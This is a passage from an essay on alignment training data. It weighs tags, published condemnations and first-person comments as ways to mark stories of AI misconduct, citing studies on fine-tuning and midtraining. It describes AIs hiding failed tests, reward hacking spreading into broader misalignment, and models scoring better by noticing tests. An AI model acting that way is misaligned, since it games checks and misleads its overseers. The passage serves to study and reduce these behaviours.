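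The developer could instead tag only the AI character's own words and decisions, leaving the narrator's account as good text. The assistant would then write after a "good" token that applied to its own conduct. This might resolve the conflict, but it requires software that can identify who is acting and speaking in every sentence, and a first-person lie would still look like an honest statement.

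The stories also differ from insults because they concern the kind of system the developer is training. A model trained on insults learns a way of speaking, but under the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on these stories learns a claim about AIs and applies it to itself. Control tokens are designed to separate ways of writing, and it is less clear that they can stop a model from learning a claim. A model trained on the sentence "AI systems hide their mistakes" learns the same thing about AI systems whether or not a "bad" token comes before it.

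Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliability tags suggest a way round this problem, but they worked because other training text contradicted the claims tagged as unreliable. Many reports of AI misconduct are true, so a developer would have to mislead the model to make it treat them as unreliable.

### What a tag, a condemnation and a comment would teach

Suppose a story describes an AI that hides a failed test. A developer could mark it in any of these ways:

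| Mark | Example | What the model would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | A "bad" token before the passage | This kind of passage follows "bad" and not "good" |
| Published condemnation | "The company's engineers said the AI was wrong to hide the result." | People disapprove when AIs hide results |
| First-person comment | "I would have reported the failed test, because people were relying on it." | The assistant reports failures, and why |

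The tag contains the least information, since it gives no reason. Its advantage is that it adds no new claim about AI.

A published condemnation gives a reason against the misbehaviour, but the AI in the text still misbehaves. Much writing about AI already contains such judgements. HAL is a villain, for example, and researchers describe deceptive models to warn about them. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on this sort of material and still chose more misaligned actions than the filtered one, so disapproval in the text apparently isn't enough. Minder and colleagues' third-person comments also had little effect on their test of values, which suggests the same.

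A first-person comment gives the assistant a response to the story and a character to adopt other than the misbehaving AI. The best evidence for using such comments is how Minder and colleagues' larger model handled the dilemmas. However, their comments covered harmful web text in general, so nobody knows whether comments on AI stories would have a larger effect.

Kutasov and colleagues found that giving reasons also helped in fine-tuning. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced its rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also discussed the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. This suggests that explaining a judgement works better than only showing the right choice, although the study used examples of good behaviour rather than labels on bad behaviour.

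A strong condemnation could also backfire. If a model is trained on text in which only wicked AIs cheat on tests, and reinforcement learning then accidentally rewards cheating, the model may learn that it is a wicked AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used documents resembling pretraining text to break the link between reward hacking and bad character. The model's cheating then no longer led to broader misalignment. Documents that strengthened the link might make broader misalignment more likely, so a comment explaining what was wrong with an act may be safer than one describing the kind of AI that commits it.

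In the discussion of Turner's post, a reader raised a similar worry about giving the good assistant its own special token. A model that has learned exactly what this character is like has also learned what its opposite would be like, so a jailbreak, or fine-tuning on a narrow fault, might bring out all the opposite traits together. The reader thought this was worth watching for, but that the effect might be negligible.

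### Whether a capable model would believe the documents

Most of these remedies depend on text written by another model. A capable model might recognise this text as synthetic and learn that it is weak evidence about the world. Tice and colleagues' documents would be easy to spot, since thousands of them cover the same dilemma and the AI always makes the same kind of choice. If a model treats such documents as a separate genre, they may affect only its answers to similar questions, which would fit OpenAI's results. Those results could also have other explanations, including too few documents and the lack of safety training.

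The objection is strongest for documents that make factual claims, such as "AI systems are honest". Stories don't need to be believed in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues found that 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories were enough to reduce misaligned actions. Such stories may work by giving the model another character to imitate, regardless of what it learns about real AIs.

Claims about a particular assistant are harder to teach a model. Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. A model can apparently learn a description of the assistant without fully applying it to itself. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the researcher Evan Hubinger has warned that this kind of problem may get worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training text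 contains far more negative expectations of such AIs.

This objection applies less to marks on real documents than to invented stories, because the report of misconduct is genuine and only the mark is new. A tag contains no claim for a model to disbelieve. A first-person comment expresses a judgement more than a fact, but a model could still learn it as something the assistant says during training. Tests can't easily rule this out. OpenAI points out that documents about misalignment may make a model better at noticing when researchers are testing it, which would improve its scores even if its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.
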